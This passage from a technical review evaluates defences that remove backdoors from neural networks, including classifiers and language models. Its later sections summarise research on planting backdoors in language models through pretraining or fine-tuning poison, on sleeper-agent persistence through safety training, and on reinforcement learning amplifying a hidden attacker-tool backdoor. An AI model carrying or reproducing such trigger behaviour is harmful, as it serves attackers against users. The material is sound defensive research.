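Ordinary fine-tuning gave inconsistent results on Trojan in that experiment, which should make readers cautious about all of these comparisons. It left an ASR of 99.61% with 10% clean data, 35.50% with 5% and 99.70% with 1%. The amount of data can hardly explain the much lower value at 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning is probably close to the threshold for removing this backdoor, so that small differences between runs decide whether it works. An ablation that compares a single run of ordinary fine-tuning with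 a single run of a penalty could therefore be off by dozens of points.

### Poisoning rate

All the ablations so far used networks with 10% of their training data poisoned, which may make ordinary fine-tuning look more effective than it is. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023), which introduced FST, found that ordinary fine-tuning does well at high poisoning rates and fails completely at low ones. It attributes this to how entangled the network's clean and backdoor features are, which varies with the poisoning rate. Zhu and colleagues' limited results are consistent with this, as the average ASR after ordinary fine-tuning was 38.81% at a poisoning rate of 10% and 64.24% at 5%.

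A penalty might then be worth more at low poisoning rates, when ordinary fine-tuning leaves more to remove. Whether this holds for TSBD is unknown, because Lin and colleagues tested only the full method at lower rates, on six attacks. It was less effective at 1%, and they suspect that NWC identifies backdoor neurons less well there. If so, the penalty would have to contribute more to removing the backdoor at that rate, where its contribution is unknown. Zhou and colleagues used a 10% rate throughout.

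After FT-SAM, the average ASR was 3.91% at a 5% poisoning rate and 3.21% at 1%, with little loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues adjusted the permitted shift between 2 and 10 for these tests, which often improved the results. A defender who cannot measure ASR could not tune the shift this way. Readers also cannot work out the benefit over ordinary fine-tuning at 1%, because Zhu and colleagues list the same figures for ordinary fine-tuning at both rates, evidently through a copying error.

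### Networks that had no backdoor

Lin and colleagues also applied TSBD, ANP and RNP to clean PreAct-ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They report that the repairs did barely any damage, except for RNP on Tiny ImageNet. However, they give the results only as a bar chart, on which a loss of one or two points would be hard to see. TSBD lowers the accuracy of a well-trained backdoored network on CIFAR-10 by about that much.

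They did not test the two stages separately on these networks. The reset probably causes most of the loss, because it erases about a tenth of the weights whether or not there is a backdoor, and unlearning will always rank some neurons highest. GN-FT and FT-SAM skip the reset and might cause a smaller loss, but neither Zhou and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues tried their method on a clean network.

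## Tests on speech, malware and language models

Zhou and colleagues tested GN-FT against seven attacks on speech networks, and the full results are more mixed than those of the ablation, which covered only three of the attacks. The method tested on malware classifiers also relies on gradient size but uses it differently. For language models, all the evidence comes from other kinds of repair.

### Spoken commands

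Zhou and colleagues used 10-word and 30-word versions of Google's Speech Commands Dataset, a collection of single-word recordings. The target label was "up". The poisoning rate was the usual 10%, and the defender's share of clean data was the usual 5%.

The five architectures were a ResNet, a small convolutional network (CNN), an LSTM, which processes a recording step by step, and two newer designs for audio, KWT and EAT. Besides Audio BadNets, Ultrasonic and JingleBack, there were four other attacks. DABA uses naturally occurring sounds as triggers, FlowMur trains a model to generate a trigger and leaves every label correct, and PBSM and VSVC alter elements of the sound itself. The only rival defence was Fine-Pruning. The averages for ten words were:

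| Network | Attacks | Before repair (accuracy / ASR, %) | Fine-Pruning | GN-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5 | 94.54 / 91.72 | 31.62 / 25.04 | 90.40 / 9.73 |
| LSTM | 5 | 94.78 / 94.85 | 70.85 / 79.57 | 87.11 / 10.85 |
| Small CNN | 3 | 90.58 / 99.62 | 63.24 / 65.03 | 80.55 / 32.17 |
| KWT | 2 | 91.32 / 96.02 | 71.51 / 20.18 | 84.26 / 16.60 |
| EAT | 2 | 95.48 / 99.54 | 10.03 / 0.00 | 95.14 / 2.86 |

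GN-FT weakened the backdoors in every network, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. EAT lost almost none, while the small CNN lost ten points and still had an average ASR of 32.17%, with JingleBack at 48.32%. Architecture may not fully explain this difference, because EAT and KWT were tested only on PBSM and VSVC, and the other three networks were tested on neither. EAT and KWT can be compared because they were tested on the same attacks, and GN-FT worked much better on EAT.

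Fine-Pruning was a very weak baseline. It left the ResNet with an average accuracy of 31.62%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning kept the same network above 90% on the three attacks in the ablation. When Liu and colleagues introduced Fine-Pruning, they stopped pruning soon after accuracy fell by 4%, and fine-tuning afterwards should restore some of the loss. On EAT, accuracy was 10.03%, about the same as guessing among ten words, so the ASR of zero shows only that a network that no longer worked did not output "up". Ordinary fine-tuning would have been a more informative baseline, but Zhou and colleagues report it for only 3 of their 27 combinations of network, dataset and attack.

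With 30 words, they tested only the ResNet and the LSTM. The ResNet's average ASR fell from 88.02% to 15.39%, and its average accuracy rose from 88.47% to 89.21%. The rise comes from the DABA network, which started at only 80.09%. The other four networks lost an average of 1.3 points of accuracy. The LSTM's ASR fell further, from 89.31% to 3.20%, but its accuracy dropped from 90.35% to 84.43%.

GN-FT failed completely on one of these backdoors, FlowMur on the 30-word ResNet, where the ASR was 41.31% before repair and 42.40% after. With ten words, FlowMur still had an ASR of 20.10% on the ResNet and 33.10% on the LSTM after repair. On the 30-word LSTM, however, its ASR fell from 46.93% to 2.72%. GN-FT brought ASR below 10% in 17 of the 27 combinations.

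Two sets of figures look unreliable. For Ultrasonic with 30 words, the ResNet and the LSTM have identical results after GN-FT, with 90.02% accuracy and 0.12% ASR. One set of results is probably a copying error, since the LSTM's accuracy after the other four repairs was between 82% and 85%. The ten-word DABA ResNet began at 99.91% accuracy, while the other four ResNets began at between 92% and 94%. Excluding it reduces the ResNets' average loss of accuracy from 4.1 points to 2.5.

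### Malware classifiers

The repair in *PBP* selects neurons with large gradients, as GN-FT's theory would suggest, and pushes them in the opposite direction from ordinary fine-tuning. It is not meant to make those gradients smaller.

The four-step repair method relies on batch-normalisation layers, which record the mean and variance of their inputs during training. Because the training data included poisoned programs, these records contain a trace of the backdoor.

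1. Train a new network from scratch on the defender's clean data, with a loss that also rewards it for matching the means and variances in the backdoored network.
2. In each layer, select the neurons of the new network with the largest gradient norms for this combined loss.
3. Add random noise to the weights of the backdoored network.
4. Fine-tune the backdoored network on clean data, and in every second round reverse the sign of the update for the selected neurons, so that their weights move to raise the clean loss.

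The second step relies on neurons in the same position having the same function in both networks, because the gradients come from the new network but the defender changes the neurons in the old one. When the new network is trained from random weights, only the loss encourages this match, by making the neurons' means and variances similar. Two neurons can have similar means and variances and still respond to different features. The noise in the third step also accounts for some of the drop in ASR, since more noise lowered both ASR and accuracy.

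The malware tests used EMBER, a dataset of Windows programs, and AndroZoo, a dataset of Android apps. In both cases, the attacker wants the network to label malware as harmless. The EMBER attack can disguise any kind of malware, while the AndroZoo attack protects only the Kuguo family. The defender had 10% of the training data. The table gives ASR in percent.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Before repair | Ordinary fine-tuning | FST | PBP |
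|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 0.5% | 99.23 | 99.50 | 99.61 | 17.83 |
| EMBER | 5% | 99.43 | 99.87 | 99.76 | 17.58 |
| AndroZoo | 0.5% | 82.91 | 81.53 | 81.12 | 3.83 |
| AndroZoo | 1% | 99.90 | 100.00 | 98.76 | 13.26 |
| AndroZoo | 2% | 99.45 | 100.00 | 0.01 | 4.73 |
| AndroZoo | 5% | 99.72 | 100.00 | 1.90 | 0.89 |

Ordinary fine-tuning had no useful effect at any poisoning rate. FST, which turns the final layer away from its old direction, worked on AndroZoo at rates of 2% and 5% with almost no loss of accuracy, but failed at lower rates and on EMBER. PBP was the only method that worked on both datasets at every poisoning rate. It lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points on EMBER and just under 2 points on AndroZoo.

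The EMBER results do not show that PBP removed a backdoor. The attacker builds the trigger from features that any malware classifier associates with harmless programs, so even a network trained without poisoned examples can have an ASR of up to 90%, far above the 17% measured after PBP. PBP seems to have made the classifier more likely to label any program as malware, and its developers confirm that the lost accuracy comes from harmless programs labelled as malware. Half of the EMBER test programs are harmless, so a loss of 2.5 points means about one extra false alarm for every 20 harmless programs, which would be hard to accept in an antivirus product.

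The AndroZoo results are more convincing, because a clean network has an ASR close to zero on this dataset. The developers also recovered some of the lost accuracy by training the repaired networks for another 20 epochs with the ordinary loss. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, accuracy rose from 96.76% to 98.18% and ASR rose from 3.83% to 5.73%. At the other three rates, accuracy rose and ASR fell, so further clean training did not restore the backdoor.

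### From labels to free text

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. No one appears to have published a test of the gradient-norm penalty on language models or on multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text.

The formula would apply to language models, because they also train on cross-entropy and computing two gradients per step is practical for a short repair. The theory about neurons is harder to apply. Many repairs of language models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. A penalty on the gradient of those matrices would only indirectly reflect the weights that hold the backdoor.

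One study, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), does find a gradient signature of backdoors in a language model. It computed the gradient of the output layer for individual training examples and found that the gradient was spread more evenly over many directions when the example was poisoned. Filtering out such examples before training kept ASR at 0% in all 16 tests. However, this gives little support to the penalty, because GradSentry needs the poisoned examples, which a defender repairing a finished model does not have. Its measure also ignores the length of the gradient, so doubling every entry leaves the result unchanged.

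Any test on a language model must also define a successful attack, because free text has no target label to count. Researchers have used several criteria:

- Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, train some models to answer every triggered prompt with a set sentence, such as "You are stupid!", and count how often the target response appears.
- Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*, count any picture caption that contains the word "banana".
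- Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, plant a backdoor that produces gibberish and measure perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, they ask another language model to judge the answers.

These criteria can give different results for the same repaired model. Suppose a backdoor makes a model refuse every triggered request with one fixed sentence. After repair, 20 of 100 triggered requests get that sentence, 50 get a refusal in other words and 30 get a helpful answer. ASR is 20% if only the exact sentence counts and 70% if any refusal does. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that keyword matching can miss harmful answers that are worded differently.

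A looser criterion causes the opposite error by counting legitimate outputs as backdoor behaviour, since some pictures do contain bananas and some requests deserve a refusal. The experimenter therefore needs a baseline. Souly and colleagues, for example, compare each model's perplexity with and without the trigger. Without this comparison, a repair that damages the model could look like a backdoor that still works, because both produce bad text.

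A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so an attack may succeed on some attempts and fail on others. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a paper on models that carry out tasks on a computer, counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the usual ASR is 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts is 48%. The second figure is closer to the risk for a model that receives the trigger many times a day.

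Language models also have no single equivalent of clean accuracy. They have to answer questions, write code, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a repair can damage one of these abilities without affecting the others.

### Consistency regularisation

The closest relative of the gradient-norm penalty that researchers have tested on language models is CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, designed for them. It adds a penalty to fine-tuning on clean data and does not require the trigger. The penalty concerns the hidden states, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. Min and colleagues observed that in a backdoored Llama-2 model, the trigger caused abrupt changes between one layer and the next, while a clean model changed more smoothly. They define the inconsistency as

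L_cons = average over layers l and tokens t of [1 − cos(H_t^(l), H_t^(l−1))]

where H_t^(l) is the hidden state of token t after layer l. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so the loss is zero if no layer changes the direction of its input.

Since the defender has no triggered text, CROW imitates the trigger. It shifts the input vectors H^(0) by a small amount in the direction that makes the layers less consistent,

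H_adv = H^(0) + ε · sign(∇L_cons)

and then trains the model to minimise

L_text + α L_cons(H_adv)

where L_text is the ordinary loss on clean text. As in SAM, each step finds a harmful shift and trains against it. But SAM shifts the weights, whereas CROW shifts the inputs, and its penalty does not include the length of any gradient.

If the penalty L_cons were exactly zero, every layer would only stretch or shrink its input, and the model could not compute much. Fine-tuning must therefore stop well short of full consistency, at a point that depends on α.

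Min and colleagues planted backdoors with 500 poisoned instructions, less than 1% of the training set, and repaired each model with 100 clean examples in under four minutes. One kind of backdoor changed the sentiment of the answer and another made the model refuse. The table shows averages over five triggers. Another language model scored helpfulness out of ten.

| Model and backdoor | ASR before repair (%) | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning (%) | ASR, CROW (%) | Helpfulness, ordinary fine-tuning | Helpfulness, CROW |
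|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 33.15 | 10.17 | 0.52 | 5.27 | 3.77 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 92.09 | 66.41 | 4.72 | 4.61 | 4.19 |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 57.23 | 30.31 | 2.08 | 5.48 | 4.59 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.12 | 62.97 | 7.00 | 4.79 | 4.56 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 53.33 | 42.51 | 1.81 | 5.30 | 3.93 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.28 | 78.36 | 1.72 | 5.11 | 4.54 |

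CROW reduced the attack success rate far more than ordinary fine-tuning did, but its models scored between 0.2 and 1.5 points lower on helpfulness than the fine-tuned ones in every comparison. Min and colleagues say CROW preserves helpfulness, which is true of the sentiment models only because they scored so badly before repair.

Some individual backdoors survived better than the averages suggest. A refusal backdoor on Llama-2-13B that combines several triggers kept an ASR of 25%. Another on Llama-2-7B kept 19.63%. Min and colleagues brought this below 3% by raising α by 1, but a defender would not have known to do so.

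Kim and colleagues retested CROW in October 2026 on two newer models with about four billion weights each. Their averages over six attacks were:

| Model | Defence | ASR (%) | Loss of capability (%) | Rise in harmful answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 69.25 | −0.77 | 1.44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | 19.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.42 | −2.00 | −2.43 |
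| Qwen3-4B | CROW | 63.25 | 4.49 | 3.55 |

CROW removed backdoors from Gemma but seriously damaged the model. On Qwen, it removed little more than ordinary fine-tuning did. The standard deviation of the ASR was above 40 points in three of the four rows, so a typical backdoor either survived almost intact or nearly disappeared. Kim and colleagues were comparing CROW with their own method and may not have tuned it as well as its developers would have. Still, a defence whose success depends this much on the model is risky for someone who cannot check the result.

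In the same paper, Kim and colleagues suggest why these repairs can make a model less safe. They found that a single direction in the hidden states captures most of a backdoor's effect and overlaps with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests. On one Gemma backdoor, removing this direction raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. Their method, NEEDLE, protects the refusal directions and limited the rise to about six points. Hybrid neurons in image classifiers pose a similar problem, but here the shared function is a safeguard, which ordinary capability tests would not measure. NEEDLE reached an average ASR of 1.67% on Gemma and 5.00% on Qwen, but it requires the defender to know the trigger.

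### Multimodal models

Fang and colleagues use regularisation to protect models that describe pictures. They apply it while the model trains on poisoned data, so it prevents a backdoor rather than removing one. For every training picture, they make a second version with a small patch masked, replaced or shuffled. A backdoored model tends to give the same fixed answer to both versions, so they penalise similar output probabilities. Two further terms keep the internal features of the two versions close and stop the model from becoming overconfident.

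The first penalty seems poorly suited to clean pictures. A small patch rarely changes what a picture shows, so a good model should also describe the picture in nearly the same way with and without the patch. Fang and colleagues argue that clean outputs vary enough for the penalty to have little effect on them. But on clean training data, the penalty lowered CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, from 98.9 to 89.4.

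With 5% of the data poisoned, the method reduced the ASR of six attacks on the OpenFlamingo model from at least 96.7% to between 27.1% and 58.6%. These are large reductions, but every attack remained usable. Two of the undefended models were also poor test cases, because the BadNets and Blended attacks left them with CIDEr scores below 2. They could barely caption pictures, and an owner would have noticed. The defence raised those scores to 45.5 and 41.3, still less than half the model's score without an attack.

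### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Developers train a language model in several stages, and a backdoor planted early can survive the later ones. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues showed in their *Sleeper Agents* experiments that some backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (recounted in Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*).

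In more recent work, Souly and colleagues showed that 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. For the largest model, that is 0.00016% of the training text, compared with the usual 10% in image benchmarks. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. ASR started at almost 100% in every version and declined only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data.

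Supervised fine-tuning on clean examples can have a larger effect. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that 3,000 fine-tuning updates reduced ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, did not consistently reduce the remaining ASR. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors from pretraining survived a full sequence of clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning in models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

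A more deliberate approach plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes this repair and adds examples of refusals when the backdoor concerns harmful requests, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Huang and colleagues tested the idea in 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, which they trained to use software tools. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In the others, the first remained at least in part, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed most of the remaining backdoors.

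In these experiments, the model also wrote a set phrase whenever it recognised a trigger, so Huang and colleagues could measure recognition separately from harmful action. They trained three models to acknowledge the second trigger but not act on it. The models still recognised this trigger every time, but its ASR fell to almost zero, so ASR alone would not have shown that the trigger still had an effect.

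Later training can strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to consult an outside tool that the attacker controls. After this stage, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, low enough that most tests would not detect a backdoor. Ordinary reinforcement learning then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on tasks like those used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other tasks. The attacker did not touch the data or the rewards at this stage. The tool returned correct answers, so the model earned more reward by consulting it than by solving the problems itself.

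## Independent evaluations

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own methods. The largest independent test, which Abad and colleagues released in November 2025, combines a survey of 183 defence papers with about 3,000 new experiments. It includes two fine-tuning methods, NAD and I-BAU, but not GN-FT, TSBD or FT-SAM. Independent evidence on FT-SAM and TSBD comes mainly from papers that used them as baselines.

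### How researchers usually test a defence

The survey covers papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. According to its introduction, over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on the full ImageNet-1K dataset. According to its conclusion, however, 73% were tested only on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's finding that most defences were tested on three datasets.

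About 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows about the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). Only around 5% reported running time, and most did not discuss how the defence affects a network without a backdoor. Lin and colleagues covered both for TSBD. None of the five most common attacks in these papers was newer than 2021.

### How NAD works

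Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) begins with ordinary fine-tuning. The defender copies the backdoored network and fine-tunes the copy, which becomes the teacher. The original network, the student, then trains on the same clean images to classify them correctly and to match the teacher's internal attention. It minimises

L(θ) + β Σ_l ‖ A_l/‖A_l‖ − T_l/‖T_l‖ ‖

where A_l and T_l are the attention maps of the student and the teacher at layer l, and β is a constant. An attention map has one number for each position in the picture, usually the sum of the squared activations of all the layer's channels there. Dividing by the length of the map removes its overall scale. If a layer had only two positions, a student map of (3, 4) would match a teacher map of (6, 8) exactly, but would be 0.28 away from a teacher map of (4, 3).

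NAD is meant to stop the student from attending to the places where a trigger would appear. But the attention maps come from clean images, so NAD, like ordinary fine-tuning, cannot directly change a neuron that is dormant on those images. The teacher may also still have the backdoor.

### NAD and I-BAU with default settings

Abad and colleagues tested the defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, with three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. They used BadNets, Blended, WaNet and two newer attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus. AdvDoor uses a trigger computed to mislead the network on almost any image, and Narcissus leaves every label correct. They ran each defence with the default settings from its published code.

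On MNIST, NAD kept accuracy between about 92% and 99% and left an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 10–18%. The table gives the CIFAR-100 results as percentages, averaged over attacks and architectures.

| Poisoning rate | NAD: accuracy | NAD: ASR | I-BAU: accuracy | I-BAU: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 68.3 | 0.6 | 39.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 65.1 | 32.0 | 39.4 | 24.6 |
| 1% | 64.5 | 33.2 | 40.2 | 24.6 |
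| 5% | 61.8 | 20.5 | 38.6 | 25.9 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 25.0 | 38.2 | 26.2 |

Without any attack or defence, the four architectures averaged 79.9% accuracy. NAD therefore lowered a clean network's accuracy by about 12 points, and I-BAU lowered it by about 40. I-BAU's accuracy was almost the same at every poisoning rate, including zero, so the loss came from the repair rather than the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, I-BAU reduced accuracy by only about three points in the tests by Zhu and colleagues.

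NAD reduced accuracy more on some architectures than on others. Convolutional networks treated with NAD had accuracies between the mid-60s and the mid-70s, compared with 72–79% for clean networks without a defence. The vision transformer started at 91% and must have lost far more, because NAD's overall average was in the 60s.

The ASR remaining after NAD also varied widely between attacks. It was 1% or less for simple localised or additive triggers, so the more complex triggers must account for most of the average. The average was lower at 5% and 20% poisoning, but this does not prove that heavier poisoning is easier to repair, because those averages exclude Narcissus, a difficult attack. Narcissus marks only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so it cannot reach the higher poisoning rates.

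The attacks were also weaker to begin with than in most of the developers' benchmarks. Before any defence, ASR on CIFAR-100 averaged about 98% for BadNets and 99% for AdvDoor, but only 59% for Blended and 43% for WaNet. Across all five attacks, the average was about 74%. A remaining ASR of 33% is therefore less impressive than it would be if every backdoor had started near 100%.

Zhu and colleagues report broadly similar results for NAD on Tiny ImageNet. NAD left an average ASR of 25.02%, well below that of ordinary fine-tuning, but reduced accuracy by 7.3 points instead of 0.6.

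### Collapse on ImageNet-1K

I-BAU and NAD both eliminated nearly all of the networks' accuracy on ImageNet-1K. Clean networks averaged 69.4% accuracy without a defence. Accuracy was between 1.0% and 2.1% after I-BAU and 0.1% after NAD, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

NAD's ASR on this dataset was 50.0% at three of the four poisoning rates and 42.9%, or three sevenths, at the other. It was also 50.0% on networks that had never had a backdoor. These averages suggest that each ruined network may have given every image the same label, which was the attacker's target in about half of the runs. They provide almost no evidence about whether NAD removes backdoors.

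A defender would notice this failure at once by measuring clean accuracy, and would try a lower learning rate or a weaker penalty. The results therefore show that the default settings do not transfer to ImageNet-1K, but they do not rule out fine-tuning there. FT-SAM worked on ImageNet when Karim and colleagues ran it.

The collapse also distorts a score that Abad and colleagues introduced to measure how much a defence's ASR varies between datasets. I-BAU was among the most consistent methods on this score, but its ASR on ImageNet-1K was low because the network could no longer classify images. A good score therefore does not mean that the defence works on every dataset.

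Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked well on ImageNet-1K, keeping accuracy around 71% and the attack success rate below 1.5%. It selects clean examples from the poisoned dataset before training, so a customer who receives only a trained network cannot use it.

### Variation between runs

Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence, using BadNets on a CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. A defender could therefore repeat a repair, get the same accuracy each time, and have very different amounts of the backdoor left.

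The developers ran each comparison only once, so a difference of one or two points in attack success rate (ASR), such as the one between TSBD and D3, could easily be chance. The much larger gap between TSBD and ordinary fine-tuning is less likely to be chance, because it is an average over eight attacks.

### Limits of the study

Abad and colleagues tested every defence with its default settings, and they acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved the results for several. They considered default settings the only fair and realistic choice, but this argument is less convincing for clean accuracy, which a defender can measure and tune for.

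The experiments cover only images and about 15 of the 183 defences. They leave out ordinary fine-tuning, so they cannot show how much NAD gains from its teacher. The study is independent of NAD and I-BAU, but four of its authors also developed BAN, which was used only to detect backdoors, not to repair networks.

### What BackdoorBench adds

BackdoorBench is larger but less independent, because it shares authors with FT-SAM and TSBD. In the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues report 11,492 attack-defence pairings across four datasets and four architectures, with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%.

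The benchmark's pattern matches the developers' tests. Most defences removed BadNets easily, but Blended, despite dating from 2017, resisted most of them on all four datasets. Most defences also had a much lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with smaller images. This fits the trend Abad and colleagues found with ImageNet-1K, although Tiny ImageNet did not cause a similar collapse.

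The results at different poisoning rates fit the FST paper's finding that ordinary fine-tuning works better on heavily poisoned networks. As the poisoning rate rose, the ASR after ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD on CIFAR-10 first increased and then fell sharply. I-BAU did relatively well at all five rates, except against a few attacks.

Wu and colleagues looked for the reason by examining an attack that leaves all labels correct. Before repair, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 92% at a 10% rate. Fine-tuning also changed neuron activations much more at the higher rate. These results support the idea that fine-tuning removes a backdoor more easily when the network fits clean data poorly.

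The example may be a special case, though. Like SIG, this attack marks every CIFAR-10 training image of the target class at a 10% poisoning rate, and that alone can lower clean accuracy. An attack that changes labels, such as BadNets, takes its images from many classes, so it should not have this effect.

NAD was also sensitive to β, the weight on matching the teacher. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, a large β severely reduced accuracy, while a small one left the Blended backdoor in place. Choosing β by clean accuracy would therefore favour a value too small to remove the backdoor.

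### A conflict over sharp minima

Wu and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss, and their results cast doubt on the theory behind NGF and FIP, which is that backdoored networks converge to sharper minima. Using 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, they found that most backdoored networks were in fairly flat regions of the clean loss. The exception was WaNet, with a highest curvature of 176.2. They describe this as very sharp, but it is less than a third of the lowest value that Karim and colleagues reported for a backdoored network.

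On triggered images, the curvature was low for LF, SIG and Trojan but high for BadNets, Input-aware, SSBA and WaNet. A defender cannot measure this curvature without the trigger. It also does not predict which backdoors are hard to remove, since ordinary fine-tuning usually fails on both LF, where the curvature is low, and SSBA, where it is high.

The two groups trained their networks separately, and differences in training can affect curvature. Even so, a sharp minimum of the clean loss does not seem to be a general feature of backdoored networks. Repair did not reliably flatten the loss either, since clean curvature stayed low after NAD but rose after the pruning method ANP.

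### Outside runs of FT-SAM and TSBD

BackdoorBench's library of 32 defences includes FT-SAM, but not TSBD or GN-FT. The most detailed outside comparison of FT-SAM and TSBD is in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, by researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT. They were promoting a rival method, but had no obvious reason to favour FT-SAM over TSBD.

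The table shows the ASR (%) that remained on their ResNet-18s after repair, for the five attacks that the developers of both methods had also used. Every ASR was at least 97% before repair.

| Attack | TSBD reset, CIFAR-10 | TSBD reset, GTSRB | TSBD reset, Tiny ImageNet | FT-SAM, CIFAR-10 | FT-SAM, GTSRB | FT-SAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.38 | 100.00 | 29.31 | 2.78 | 100.00 | 0.23 |
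| Blended | 3.66 | 78.62 | 0.05 | 4.50 | 60.78 | 0.17 |
| Trojan | 3.57 | 99.99 | 0.22 | 2.06 | 43.53 | 0.26 |
| Input-aware | 8.37 | 6.96 | 83.85 | 1.01 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| WaNet | 83.56 | 94.20 | 99.88 | 1.28 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Average | 38.1 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 2.3 | 40.9 | 0.3 |

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to close to the 2.47% average its developers reported, and accuracy fell by less than a percentage point. On Tiny ImageNet it also removed the backdoors, but accuracy fell by about eight points, compared with four in the developers' tests. With a larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average ASR after FT-SAM was 6.46% across six attacks, and 26.27% for BadNets.

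On GTSRB, however, FT-SAM had no effect on BadNets, and Blended and Trojan still worked much of the time. The settings may partly explain this. Zhu and colleagues used a shift four times as large on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, while the NTT researchers followed BackdoorBench's configuration. If that configuration kept the smaller shift, the repair would have been too mild.

The BadNets backdoors in these tests were also much harder to remove than the BadNets backdoors of Lin and colleagues and of Zhu and colleagues, which ordinary fine-tuning had nearly eliminated on CIFAR-10. The trigger was a picture of a sunflower instead of a white square, and Fine-Pruning, which ends with ordinary fine-tuning, left an ASR of at least 99.9% on all three datasets.

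### Why TSBD did so much worse

The TSBD columns show results for only part of the method, the reset of suspect weights, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. The NTT researchers tried TSBD's second stage, fine-tuning with the gradient-norm penalty, but replaced it after finding that accuracy "dropped significantly".

Leaving out the penalty cannot by itself explain the gap. When Lin and colleagues followed the reset with ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, ASR for BadNets was 1.69%. The NTT team's BadNets network had an ASR of 91.38% and a clean accuracy of only 29.22%, even after 50 epochs of fine-tuning. A network that gives most images the target label would produce roughly this combination, which suggests that the repair failed, not just that the backdoor survived it.

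The WaNet results are another reason to suspect TSBD's reset or its implementation. TSBD and Fine-Pruning used the same fine-tuning settings in these tests, but Fine-Pruning reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.79% on CIFAR-10 and 0.17% on Tiny ImageNet. Resetting the weights that moved most during unlearning evidently worked much worse here than pruning inactive neurons. Either the reset left these networks in a state where fine-tuning could not remove the backdoor, or the code was adapted to them incorrectly.

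Another experiment in the same paper suggests how fine-tuning could undo a reset. The researchers pruned neurons that their method had linked to the backdoor, then fine-tuned the network on clean data. On GTSRB, pruning reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.30%, but fine-tuning raised it to 98.81%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised it from 37.74% after pruning to 100%. Pruning had evidently left enough of the backdoor for clean training to restore it.

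If the same thing happened after TSBD's reset, these networks would have been an ideal test of the gradient-norm penalty. The penalty might have had to prevent ASR from rising again by 80 or 90 points, rather than the few points in Lin and colleagues' ablation. The NTT researchers abandoned the penalty and do not report its ASR, so their results cannot show whether it would have succeeded.

The loss of accuracy is still informative because it conflicts with the ablation by Lin and colleagues, in which the penalty slightly raised accuracy on three of the four networks. The learning rate, the network or an error in the code could explain the difference. Repeating both versions from the same reset networks would show which is responsible.

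### How far the original claims hold up

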